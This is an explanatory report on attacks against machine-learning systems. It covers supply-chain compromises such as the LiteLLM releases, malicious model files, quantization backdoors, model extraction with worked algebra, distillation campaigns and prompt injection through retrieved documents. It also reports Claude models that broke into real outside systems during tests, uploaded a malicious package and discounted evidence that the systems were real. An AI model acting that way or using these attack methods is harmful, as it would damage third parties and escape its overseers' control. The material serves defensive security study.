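In white-box evasion, an attacker usually starts from the gradient of the score *f*(*x*). The gradient measures how much the score would change if each feature of the input changed slightly, so it shows which changes would lower the score fastest. The attacker needs the model's parameters, or a good imitation of the model, to compute the gradient.

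Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence that criminals do this. They found no incident in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI, that stemmed from inputs of this kind. They also persuaded a security company to share data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers closely examined a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

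This is good evidence that simple tricks still cause problems for a modern detector. It is weaker evidence that no real attackers compute gradients, because the sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about. If an attacker had used gradients to make a page that the detector confidently passed, that page would not have been in the sample. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

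They also studied a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries, but a criminal who pays people by the hour might prefer the third-placed team's method.

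More recent work has repeated the claim without testing it again. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade detection. It adds that outsiders can't normally query such software and that attackers can't freely change network traffic features that depend on one another. These are good reasons to expect few gradient attacks on intrusion detectors, but they aren't observations of what attackers do.

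### What recorded attacks show

Another approach is to collect public reports of attacks. *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024), a study for the UK government, found 23 reported attacks or vulnerabilities in AI systems in production. According to the text, less than 30% were actual security incidents, but the appendix lists seven (slightly more than 30%). The rest are 14 proofs of concept and two red-team exercises (attacks by authorised testers).

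Garraghan doesn't count the cases by stage, but the descriptions are detailed enough to sort them by where the attack or failure took place. The table lists poisoning under monitoring when the data comes from users after launch, because this kind of poisoning works through retraining.

| Stage | Actual incidents | Red-team exercises and proofs of concept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0 | 0 | 0 |
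| Development | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 16 | 23 |

A few cases could fit a different lifecycle stage. For example, one proof of concept puts a backdoor into models taken from published Android apps, which some people would count as a supply-chain attack during development.

Nearly all the demonstrations target deployed systems, mostly through their inputs and outputs, while the real incidents are spread more evenly. Seven incidents are too few to establish a pattern, and two of them aren't clearly attacks: a misconfiguration that exposed source code and a bug that showed users the titles of other people's chats. In the other five, none of which is described as using gradients, fraudsters twice fooled identity checks, users twice fed bad material to systems that learned from it, and someone published a malicious software package.

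Garraghan also writes that all major types of attack had succeeded in security incidents in production. Garraghan seems to count demonstrations as incidents, since model extraction appears only among the proofs of concept.

Over 40% of the published attacks used publicly available information about a model, or a public address through which anyone could get data from it. Companies have reason to take that seriously, but researchers carried out most of the 23 attacks, and they depend on public access more than a criminal with stolen credentials would.

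DSIT's 2024 risk assessment also has 23 case studies. The two sets can't simply be added together, because both draw on public reports and may include the same events. DSIT's set also mixes real attacks with proofs of concept, and the assessment acknowledges that a scarcity of real cases limited its conclusions. Its consultants reviewed 100 earlier publications on AI risk, of which 22 discussed data collection and preparation, 19 discussed model development, and only 7 discussed distribution and maintenance. Evidently, people outside academia also paid little attention to what happens after release.

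The MITRE ATLAS examples in *Towards Secure MLOps* have the same weakness. They include red-team exercises as well as real incidents, so they can't show how often criminals use each technique.

### How disclosure distorts the counts

Researchers who break into a system have strong reasons to publish, while companies that suffer attacks have reasons to keep quiet, so any count of public reports will contain too many demonstrations relative to real attacks. Garraghan's selection criteria favoured cases with responsible disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the owner before telling the public. Criminals don't do that, so the criteria probably added to the bias.

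Companies also can't report attacks they don't notice. Garraghan gives this as one reason the true number is likely to be higher, and Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers couldn't detect attacks on machine learning. A fraud that costs millions eventually shows up in someone's accounts, and one of the identity frauds is public because American prosecutors announced the culprit's sentence. But someone who copies a model through its normal interface may look like any other customer, and an attacker who tampers with logs removes the evidence of the attack. The lack of recorded attacks on monitoring is therefore weak evidence that they don't happen.

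Anonymous surveys reduce the fear of publicity, but respondents can still describe only what they noticed, and many of those who told Grosse and colleagues about an incident gave few details. Decoys avoid both problems. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of fake AI agents that the security company Zenity set up to watch how real attackers behave. A decoy can record attacks that no company would report, but only from outsiders who find it and think it worth attacking, so it can't show what a contractor with a grudge does to a bank's training records.

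### The case for laboratory attacks

Researchers can accept all this and still defend studying worst-case attacks. Arp and colleagues criticise laboratory-only evaluation and also recommend white-box attacks where possible, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The two positions are compatible because a researcher can give the attacker full knowledge and still test a realistic system.

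Weak tests can make a useless defence look good, and a company that relies on them may wrongly believe it is protected. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined defences that made standard attacks fail by making a model's gradients uninformative. The harmful inputs still existed, and the paper introduced other techniques for finding them. These techniques got past seven of the nine defences it examined from a leading machine-learning conference that year.

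Attackers may also be able to find roughly the same weaknesses without gradients as with them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses the gradient to pick promising changes to a file, tries many of them and keeps the best. The researchers suggest that an attacker without the gradient could pick changes at random instead, presumably with more attempts. This doesn't show whether a criminal would think it worth the time.

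Attack techniques can also spread from research to real attackers. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes attackers who learn from academic papers and use the same free toolkits as researchers. They could also compute gradients on a public model to craft an attack, then try it on a company's fine-tuned version. Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey shows that such versions are common. This approach is plausible, but there is little evidence that criminals have used it. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works, so a company that blocks simple attacks may make advanced ones more attractive.

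These arguments justify white-box research on models, but not the neglect of model files, servers and alerts, which no such test examines.

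## How can a model be compromised during development without poisoned training data?

An attacker can tamper with a bank's fraud detector without changing the payment records used to train it. Data scientists build the model with other people's software, often start from a model someone else trained, and send the result through several automated systems before release. Each step runs code or stores a file that an attacker could replace.

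### From the laptop to the release package

A data scientist starts work by installing open-source packages on a laptop. Most packages depend on others, which the installer also fetches, so the data scientist may run code from dozens of strangers. That code has the same access to the laptop as the data scientist, so malicious code can read the passwords and keys stored there or edit the training script. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, a package for calling the French company Mistral's models, in a campaign that hit more than 170 packages. LiteLLM, the maker of another AI package, explained at the time that the malware ran as soon as a program imported mistralai.

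Data scientists also share notebooks, which mix notes and charts with runnable code. A colleague may treat one as a document and run it without reading every line. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites a 2022 incident involving Google Colab, an online notebook service, as a warning about malicious scripts hidden in notebooks.

Many projects start from a model on a public hub such as Hugging Face. The model's parameters may contain a backdoor, and loading the file may run malicious code on the developer's laptop.

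During training, an experiment tracker records the data version, settings, code and results of each run, so the team can compare runs or return to an earlier one. Someone who can edit those records could make a tampered run look like the best. The team then puts the chosen model in a model registry, which stores models for deployment. If an attacker replaces a file there, every later deployment installs the replacement, even though the training data and code are clean.

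Finally, a build pipeline tests the code, packages it with the model and publishes the result. Its automated jobs need credentials to fetch private code and publish releases. These credentials are often tokens, which work like passwords. An attacker who can run a job in the pipeline can often read its tokens.

Stolen credentials can give an attacker access to all of these systems at once. *Towards Secure MLOps* reports IBM research on three commercial platforms for building models, including Microsoft's and Google's, where an attacker with valid credentials could steal models and training data or poison the data. A software patch can't prevent this, because the platform is working as intended for an authorised user. The survey also describes a misconfiguration at the facial recognition company Clearview AI that exposed credentials giving access to its private code.

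### Why loading a model file can run code

A model in use is an object in the computer's memory that contains other objects, such as layers, settings and arrays of numbers. Python's pickle format saves such an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, which the loader carries out in order. Some instructions store a number or a piece of text. Others gather stored items into a list, or look up a function by name and call it with stored items as arguments. Pickle needs function calls because the only way to recreate an object is often to call the function that builds it.

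The loader doesn't distinguish between a function that builds a layer and one that starts another program, so an attacker can make a file with an instruction that calls a harmful function. The loader will run that function before the model scores any payments. The remaining instructions can rebuild a good model, so accuracy tests won't reveal the attack.

Python's documentation warns against loading pickle files from untrusted sources, but PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building and training models, still uses the format for some of its methods of saving them.

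Other formats have had similar problems. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) describes a flaw disclosed in early 2025 in the framework Keras, whose own file format was supposed to be safe. A Keras file names the components of a model, and the loader finds and creates them. An attacker could abuse that process to run code of their choice, even with the framework's "safe mode" on. Another flaw let a file turn safe mode off while it was loading.

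Some attacks begin only when the model makes its first prediction. TensorFlow, another major framework, has legitimate functions that read files or use the network, and a model can include them in its calculations. In a technique called TensorAbuse, an attacker combines these functions to steal a file or gain remote access to the machine.

The same Milan group had examined model loading more broadly in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). They found several previously unknown flaws that let a model run code in frameworks with advertised security settings, and concluded that no file format can guarantee safe loading. Their survey found that users trusted the security settings.

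### What the usual defences miss

The simplest defence is to share only the model's weights. A file in the safetensors format has a header that lists the name, type, size and position of each array of weights, followed by the arrays themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to carry out. But the user also needs code that defines the layers and prepares the inputs. As Digregorio and colleagues point out, weights-only sharing shifts the need for trust to that code. It also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

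Scanners search a file for suspicious functions or known attack patterns without running it. They need so little computing power that a hub can use them on every upload, but they tend to miss new techniques. After the Keras flaw became public, Hugging Face added detection rules for it from one security company. Weeks later, other scanners on the hub still didn't flag files that exploited it.

A digital signature lets people detect tampering with a file. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on every byte, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file hasn't changed since. The signature shows who approved the file but not whether it is safe, so it offers no protection if an attacker stole the private key or changed the file before the publisher signed it.

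In sandboxed loading, engineers open the model file in an isolated environment with no valuable data, credentials or network access. This limits the damage even from an unknown attack, if the isolation works. But if they use the sandbox only for inspection, malicious code may stay inactive there and start once they move the model to a normal machine.

### Watching what a model does

Digregorio and colleagues tried to detect malicious model files by their behaviour. A program has to ask the operating system to open a file, contact a server or start another program, and these requests are called system calls. Ordinary software makes such varied calls that an unusual one may be weak evidence of an attack. The researchers expected models to be more predictable, because the machine-learning framework handles most operations in much the same way for every model. For example, a model loaded from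 a local file shouldn't need to contact a remote server.

The researchers first ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and recorded what each one did. An analyst then checked every new kind of action and allowed it only if an attacker couldn't abuse it through an untrusted file. This produced separate lists of permitted actions for loading and inference, each with 4 to 21 entries. Their tool, RE-MOAT, starts recording just before the framework loads or runs a model, stops just afterwards, and flags any action that isn't on the relevant list.

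The first test used 31 proofs of concept: 4 from TensorAbuse, 23 based on eight published flaws, and 4 based on a Keras weakness that wasn't yet public. RE-MOAT detected all of them. The researchers had fixed the lists beforehand and used vulnerable versions of the frameworks or turned their protections off, so each attack was new to the tool. However, every attack had one of four goals, such as leaking a file or gaining remote access, so the test covers few of the things an attacker might do after getting into a computer.

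Next, the researchers collected 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories updated in 2025. They excluded about 12% that needed extra software, which left 77,974. RE-MOAT flagged 23 files, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. Some ran operating system commands, and others opened a connection that an attacker could use to control the machine.

That is about one file in 3,400, and the absence of false alarms is impressive. But the researchers report no check of the unflagged files, so nobody knows how many malicious ones RE-MOAT missed. They also tested only loading, so they would have missed an attack that starts at the first prediction. The true share of malicious files could therefore be higher.

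The last test compared RE-MOAT with five other tools on 334 models from earlier research. The results depend heavily on what counts as malicious. After one correction, the original labels marked 80 models as malicious. The researchers relabelled 21 of these as harmless because they did no damage when loaded. Eighteen only printed a message or did something similar, and the other three contained code that failed or never ran.

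| Tool | How it works | False alarms, new labels (of 275) | Misses, new labels (of 59) | False alarms, original labels (of 254) | Misses, original labels (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scans for known patterns | 35 | 5 | 16 | 7 |
| ModelTracer | Watches for a fixed set of suspicious actions | 1 | 17 | 1 | 38 |
| PyTorch weights-only mode | Allows only what is needed to load weights | 117 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
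| PickleBall | Restricts loading with a policy for each model | 73 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| Fickling | Allows only listed libraries | 117 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| RE-MOAT | Allows only listed actions in each phase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |

RE-MOAT makes no mistakes with the new labels but misses 26% of the malicious models with the original ones. The relabelling makes sense if the aim is to detect attacks on the computer. But a bank might prefer to reject any model file that runs unexplained code, even if the code only prints a greeting. The stricter tools are better at that.

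PyTorch's weights-only mode blocked more than a third of the harmless models under either set of labels, mostly because it isn't meant to load complete models or ones that rely on outside libraries. Engineers who need such a model may turn the protection off.

RE-MOAT has no defence against malicious code that detects the tool and does nothing harmful while being monitored. The researchers know of no model files that contain such code yet. Attacks on the model's predictions are also outside the tool's intended scope. If someone had trained the fraud detector to approve payments with a certain trigger, RE-MOAT would not flag it, because the model would load and run normally.

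### PyTorch, December 2022

A package can be dangerous even if nobody has broken into the project that uses it. In 2022, PyTorch's experimental "nightly" builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own download site. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, so an outsider registered it and uploaded a malicious package.

Pip, the standard installer, checked both places and took the copy on PyPI. Anyone who used it to install the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December could therefore get the malicious package. When a program imported the package, the malware collected details of the machine, the user's login keys and up to 1,000 files from the home folder. It sent them out disguised as internet address lookups, which many networks allow.

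This trick is called dependency confusion. The PyTorch team removed the dependency, renamed its own package and reserved the new name on PyPI. The stable releases were unaffected. The attacker hadn't changed any PyTorch code or stolen a key, so a review of the project's source code would not have revealed the malware.

### LiteLLM, March and October 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets developers use more than 100 language models through one interface. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026.

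The first case began with Trivy, a security scanner. According to the internet company Akamai, attackers exploited a misconfigured automated job in Trivy's code repository and stole a token. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the compromised scanner exposed a token that the attackers used to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. When someone installed the package, the malware collected credentials that could help the attackers break into more projects.

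Accounts of the damage differ. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads over 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM stated that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, and *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an analysis that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. An August news report, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026), said that more than 2,500 organisations may have had credentials exposed. None of these figures counts confirmed thefts.

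The malware spread quickly because many systems install the newest version automatically. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations did so. The analysis Willison cited found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions to be installed. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reported that users of its official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were safe because the image specified exact versions.

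Afterwards, LiteLLM built a new pipeline with stronger checks and adopted Trusted Publishing. Under this system, PyPI accepts short-lived tokens from an approved release process instead of a permanent token that a thief could use months later. In October, an attacker took control of the release process itself.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the company's investigation, reports that on 27 May someone at the company accidentally put the master key to an internal system in a public code repository. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

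The master key gave access to an experimental platform for AI agents that write code. The platform held a token for GitHub, the service where LiteLLM keeps its code, so that the agents could propose changes. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, although the platform could have used an account with narrow permissions. On 10 October, the attacker used the master key to get the token, which gave them control of every repository. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but not when they use this kind of token.

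The attacker then ran automated jobs in internal repositories to extract more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers. With several identities, they could propose a change from one account and approve it from another, which looks like normal teamwork in the logs. They tried to make the release system fetch its package from a malicious repository, but strict approval rules stopped them, so they used the owner's token to switch those rules off.

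A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. Staff had relaxed that requirement the same week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could release a new version. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the requirement anyway.

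The malicious version appeared at 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The company noticed shortly before 13:00, and PyPI froze the release by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20, partly because the company had to wake the people with access to them.

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) traced the theft of credentials to Python's startup hooks, which run code whenever Python starts. The malware therefore ran even if a program never used LiteLLM (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Martin also reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals do this to run AI services at the victim's expense. By 26 October,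 no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

A signature check would not have caught the malicious release, because LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" it. In November the company stopped signing with a stored key, so there is no longer a key to steal. This change doesn't protect users if an attacker controls the signing pipeline.

Waiting to install new versions would have helped more. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in the last few days. PyPI removed or froze the malicious LiteLLM packages within three hours in both cases, so a three-day cooldown would have kept them out. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them. PyPI also recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of each package so that an installer can't silently fetch a new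 one.

There is no public evidence that either LiteLLM attack altered anyone's model. The attackers were trying to steal credentials. But a stolen credential for the bank's model registry would let an attacker replace the fraud detector, and to the bank this might look like an authorised user uploading a new version.

### Changes after the final test

Engineers often change a model after they have tested it. They may compress it to run on cheaper hardware or convert it to the format that the serving software needs. These changes can alter the model's outputs even when no one intends harm. For example, if a bank blocks payments that score 0.9 or higher, and rounding the parameters lowers a fraudulent payment's score from 0.903 to 0.898, the bank no longer blocks it.

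An attacker can also exploit the rounding. If compression rounds each parameter to the nearest 0.1, both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3, so many different models turn into the same compressed one. An attacker can look for a model that behaves well at full precision but becomes harmful after rounding. Egashira, Vero and colleagues demonstrated this with language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). One of their models wrote mostly secure code until it was compressed. A bank that tests only the original would approve the model and then make it harmful by compressing it.

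Converting a model to safetensors carries another risk, because the converter must first load the original file. If that file is a malicious pickle, its code runs on the machine doing the conversion, which may be a build server that holds access tokens. The resulting safetensors file can be harmless to load even though the attack has already succeeded.

The bank can reduce these risks by converting untrusted files in a sandbox, repeating its tests on the exact file it will release, and recording that file's hash in the registry. The server can then refuse any file with a different hash. A backdoor could still survive if the tests never include its trigger.

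### When the test environment is the weak point

Test environments need protection too. Engineers may copy real payment records and working credentials into them to make tests realistic, then guard these environments less carefully than the live service.

A test environment also has to keep the system being tested from affecting the outside world. Between July and September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic also blamed the models for discounting evidence that the systems were real.

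No outside attacker was involved in these cases. A developer who tests a suspicious model file in a sandbox relies on the same kind of isolation, and can check it before each test by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox.

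## What can an attacker do through a deployed model's normal inputs and outputs?

An attacker who can't get into the bank's build pipeline can still attack its deployed models through their normal inputs and outputs. Without stealing a password, a thief can make payments, a competitor can open an account and pay for answers, and a stranger can send an email that an AI assistant will later read. Academics have studied most of these attacks heavily, but often under conditions not found in a real service.

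### Copying a model with algebra

Suppose the bank offers its fraud detector to shops through an application programming interface (API), an address where other programs send payments and receive scores. Suppose also that the detector is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

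*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w·x* + *b*)))

Here *x* is the list of *d* features, *w* is the list of *d* weights, and *w·x* means each weight times its feature, added together. Rearranging gives:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w·x* + *b*

The attacker chose *x* and received *p*, so the only unknowns are the *d* weights and *b*. Each query gives one linear equation, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for them, as long as no equation can be derived from the others.

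Three queries are enough when there are two features. The first feature is the amount in hundreds of pounds, and the second is the distance from the last purchase in hundreds of kilometres.

| Query (amount, distance) | Probability returned | log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | Probability rounded to two decimals | Same logarithm after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.0474 | −3.0 | 0.05 | −2.94 |
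| (1, 0) | 0.0998 | −2.2 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0759 | −2.5 | 0.08 | −2.44 |

The attacker uses the unrounded probabilities to get *b* = −3 from the first query. The second query adds one unit of amount and raises the total by 0.8, so the weight on amount is 0.8. The third query gives a weight of 0.5 on distance, so the attacker now has the whole model.

If the bank rounds its scores to two decimals, the same calculation gives −2.94, 0.75 and 0.50, so the copy is slightly wrong. For a purchase 200 km from the last one, the real detector blocks payments above about £525, while the copy blocks those above about £554.

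Rounding turns each equation into a range. A reported score of 0.50 could be anything from 0.495 to 0.505, which puts the logarithm between −0.02 and 0.02. A reported 0.99 puts it between 4.18 and 5.29. Rounding doesn't prevent the attack, but the attacker needs more queries to narrow these ranges.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested the attack on models they had trained on public data. Copying a two-class logistic regression took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data, so copying a model trained on ten million payments takes as many queries as copying one with the same features trained on ten thousand.

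They also attacked live services from Amazon and BigML, using models in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. They copied one Amazon model in 70 seconds with 650 queries.

Rounding confidence values to four or five decimals made no difference to the attack in tests on logistic regressions with several classes. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than attacks that used only labels. Some decision trees, which classify an input through a series of checks on its features, were more sensitive to rounding. The attacker used the exact confidence value to recognise which path an input had taken through the tree, and rounding made different paths look alike.

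The obvious defence is to return only the label. The table shows how much that raised the number of queries.

| Type of model | Output the attacker sees | Average queries | Agreement between copy and original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | Probabilities | 41 | 100% |
| Logistic regression, two classes | Labels only | 827 | Over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | Probabilities | 260 | 100% |
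| Logistic regression, several classes | Labels only | 26,000 | Over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | Probabilities | 5,410 | Over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | Labels only | 108,200 | 98–99% |

This defence also makes the model less useful to honest customers. A shop that receives only "block" or "allow" can't set a stricter limit for expensive goods or send borderline payments to a person for review.

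An attacker can use a copy of a model to mount further attacks. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a face recognition model with 41,216 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in the original model's training data. They estimated that attacking the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries.

The experiments leave out much of what would slow a real attacker. The researchers could usually choose every feature freely, whereas a cardholder, for example, can only make real payments. The researchers also often knew what type of model they were copying. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, more than a third of practitioners said outsiders couldn't query their systems at all.

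### Part of a production language model, 2024

Modern language models have far too many parameters to solve for them all this way, but in 2024 researchers recovered one layer of several commercial models.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it computes a list of *h* numbers that summarises the text so far, then multiplies this list by a matrix **W** to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but *h* is usually a few thousand, so a few thousand numbers determine all 100,000 scores.

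An attacker can find *h*, the model's width, by collecting the list of scores for each of many random prompts. None of the first *h* lists is a linear combination of earlier ones, but every list after that is. The attacker can also recover **W** from the lists, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

No commercial API returned all the scores, but some, including OpenAI's and Google's, showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, combined these two features to reconstruct the full list. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the final layer of two of its smaller models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the exact width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering the final layer would cost about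 $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

OpenAI confirmed the widths, so this is unusually solid evidence that the attack worked on a production model. The attack is less useful for stealing a model, because the researchers saw no obvious way to recover a second layer and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last one.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers told them about the flaw. Removing the control over token scores would block the attack, but developers use it to restrict what a model writes. Forbidding customers to use it together with the probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive and keeps each feature available separately. Adding enough noise to the scores would also work but could make the model less useful.

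### Distillation on a large scale

A competitor can acquire a model's abilities without its parameters through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The practice is disputed when a company distills someone else's model against the owner's terms.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

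These totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed, so a limit on each account would do little. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of variations on the same prompt.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in a joint advisory. They named six companies, traced the activity back to at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies didn't publish their evidence, and some details are hard to reconcile. For example, they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic released it in September 2025.

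The same month, OpenAI disclosed a campaign aimed at its models' reasoning, the text a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI doesn't show customers the full reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, explains that attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and got the model to write it out in plain text. They didn't need to break the encryption, because the system accepted reasoning from a different conversation, a flaw OpenAI has since fixed.

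On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had grown to 15,000. OpenAI linked a core group of them to Moonshot but published no technical evidence.

The reasoning is valuable because it shows a student model how to reach an answer. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese report on Anthropic's defences, that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a test of software repairs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full text therefore helps, but an attacker can still train a capable model on the summaries.

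Both companies report large improvements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new methods reduced the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal attacks recovered protected reasoning from earlier prompts 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's estimate covers real traffic but only the distillation the company can detect, while OpenAI's figures cover attacks its own testers tried.

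The defences have drawbacks for both developers and Anthropic. 许 reports that Anthropic's newer models no longer let new API accounts edit the model's earlier context, so some developers had to change their software. Anthropic also charges for requests that its filters block, even though the filters occasionally stop an honest customer. The company says turning distillers away cost it meaningful revenue. O'Shei objects that developers need to see the model's reasoning, because it often contains the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong.

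The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer gets worse answers without knowing it.

None of this prevents a company from buying other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct attacks. The people asking the questions are ordinary customers, so the model's owner sees nothing unusual.

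### Evading a detector with few attempts

Evasion is one of the attacks academics have studied most. An attacker with full knowledge of the two-feature detector can work out that cutting a payment by £100 lowers the total by 0.8, while choosing a shop 100 km closer lowers it by 0.5. The gradient gives the same information for a model with thousands of features.

A thief with a stolen card sees only approvals and refusals. In principle, they could find the £525 limit by repeatedly trying the amount halfway between the highest approved payment and the lowest refused one. Starting from a range of £0 to £1,000, this takes seven payments to get within £10. But seven quick payments on one card are suspicious. Each payment may also change features such as the time since the last purchase, which would move the limit during the search.

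Real systems also process inputs before the model receives them. An image service may shrink and compress a photograph, which can erase tiny changes that an attacker calculated for the original. A laboratory test that feeds altered images straight into the model skips this processing.

An attacker without access to a model's internals can practise on an imitation, which needn't be very accurate. Tramèr and colleagues describe work by Nicolas Papernot's team in which the imitation agreed with the target on only about 80% of inputs. Altered inputs that fooled the imitation still had a high chance of fooling the target.

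A similar attack worked against Proofpoint's commercial email filter in 2019. The filter wrote its scores into message headers, where recipients could read them. Security researchers collected these scores, trained an imitation filter on them, and used it to learn how to write messages that would score better. The flaw is in the public vulnerability database as CVE-2019-20634.

The attackers in this case needed a real product's scores but not its model's gradients. Many real attackers who evade detection need even less. For example, the phishing pages that confused the commercial detector studied by Apruzzese and colleagues used decades-old tricks.

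Hiding the scores is a defence that takes little effort, but it makes it harder for administrators to find out why a filter blocked a message. Operators can also limit attempts or look for suspicious series of queries, though Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often evade this kind of detection. Engineers can also use adversarial training, which adds altered inputs with correct labels to the training data. This slows training, often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and mainly protects against the kinds of alteration the engineers included.

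### Why a language model may obey a document

Suppose the bank gives its fraud analysts an assistant built on a language model. An analyst asks for a summary of a disputed payment, and the software retrieves the customer's letter and adds it to the model's input. If the letter includes an instruction for the assistant to recommend a refund, the assistant may follow it.

Conventional software can avoid this kind of confusion. When a program searches a database for a name, it can send the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the analyst's question and the customer's letter as one sequence of tokens, and it uses all of them to predict what comes next.

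Developers can put labels around the letter and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. This makes the model less likely to obey those instructions, but it still has to interpret the labels and the letter by the same process. Operators also can't ban instructions from documents, because ordinary letters and emails are full of requests.

An attacker can do more harm when the assistant has access to more data and tools. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant ones to the model's input. If outsiders can add documents to the collection, they can get text into the model's input without having an account. If the assistant can also read private files and send data elsewhere, that text can include instructions to leak the files.

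### EchoLeak

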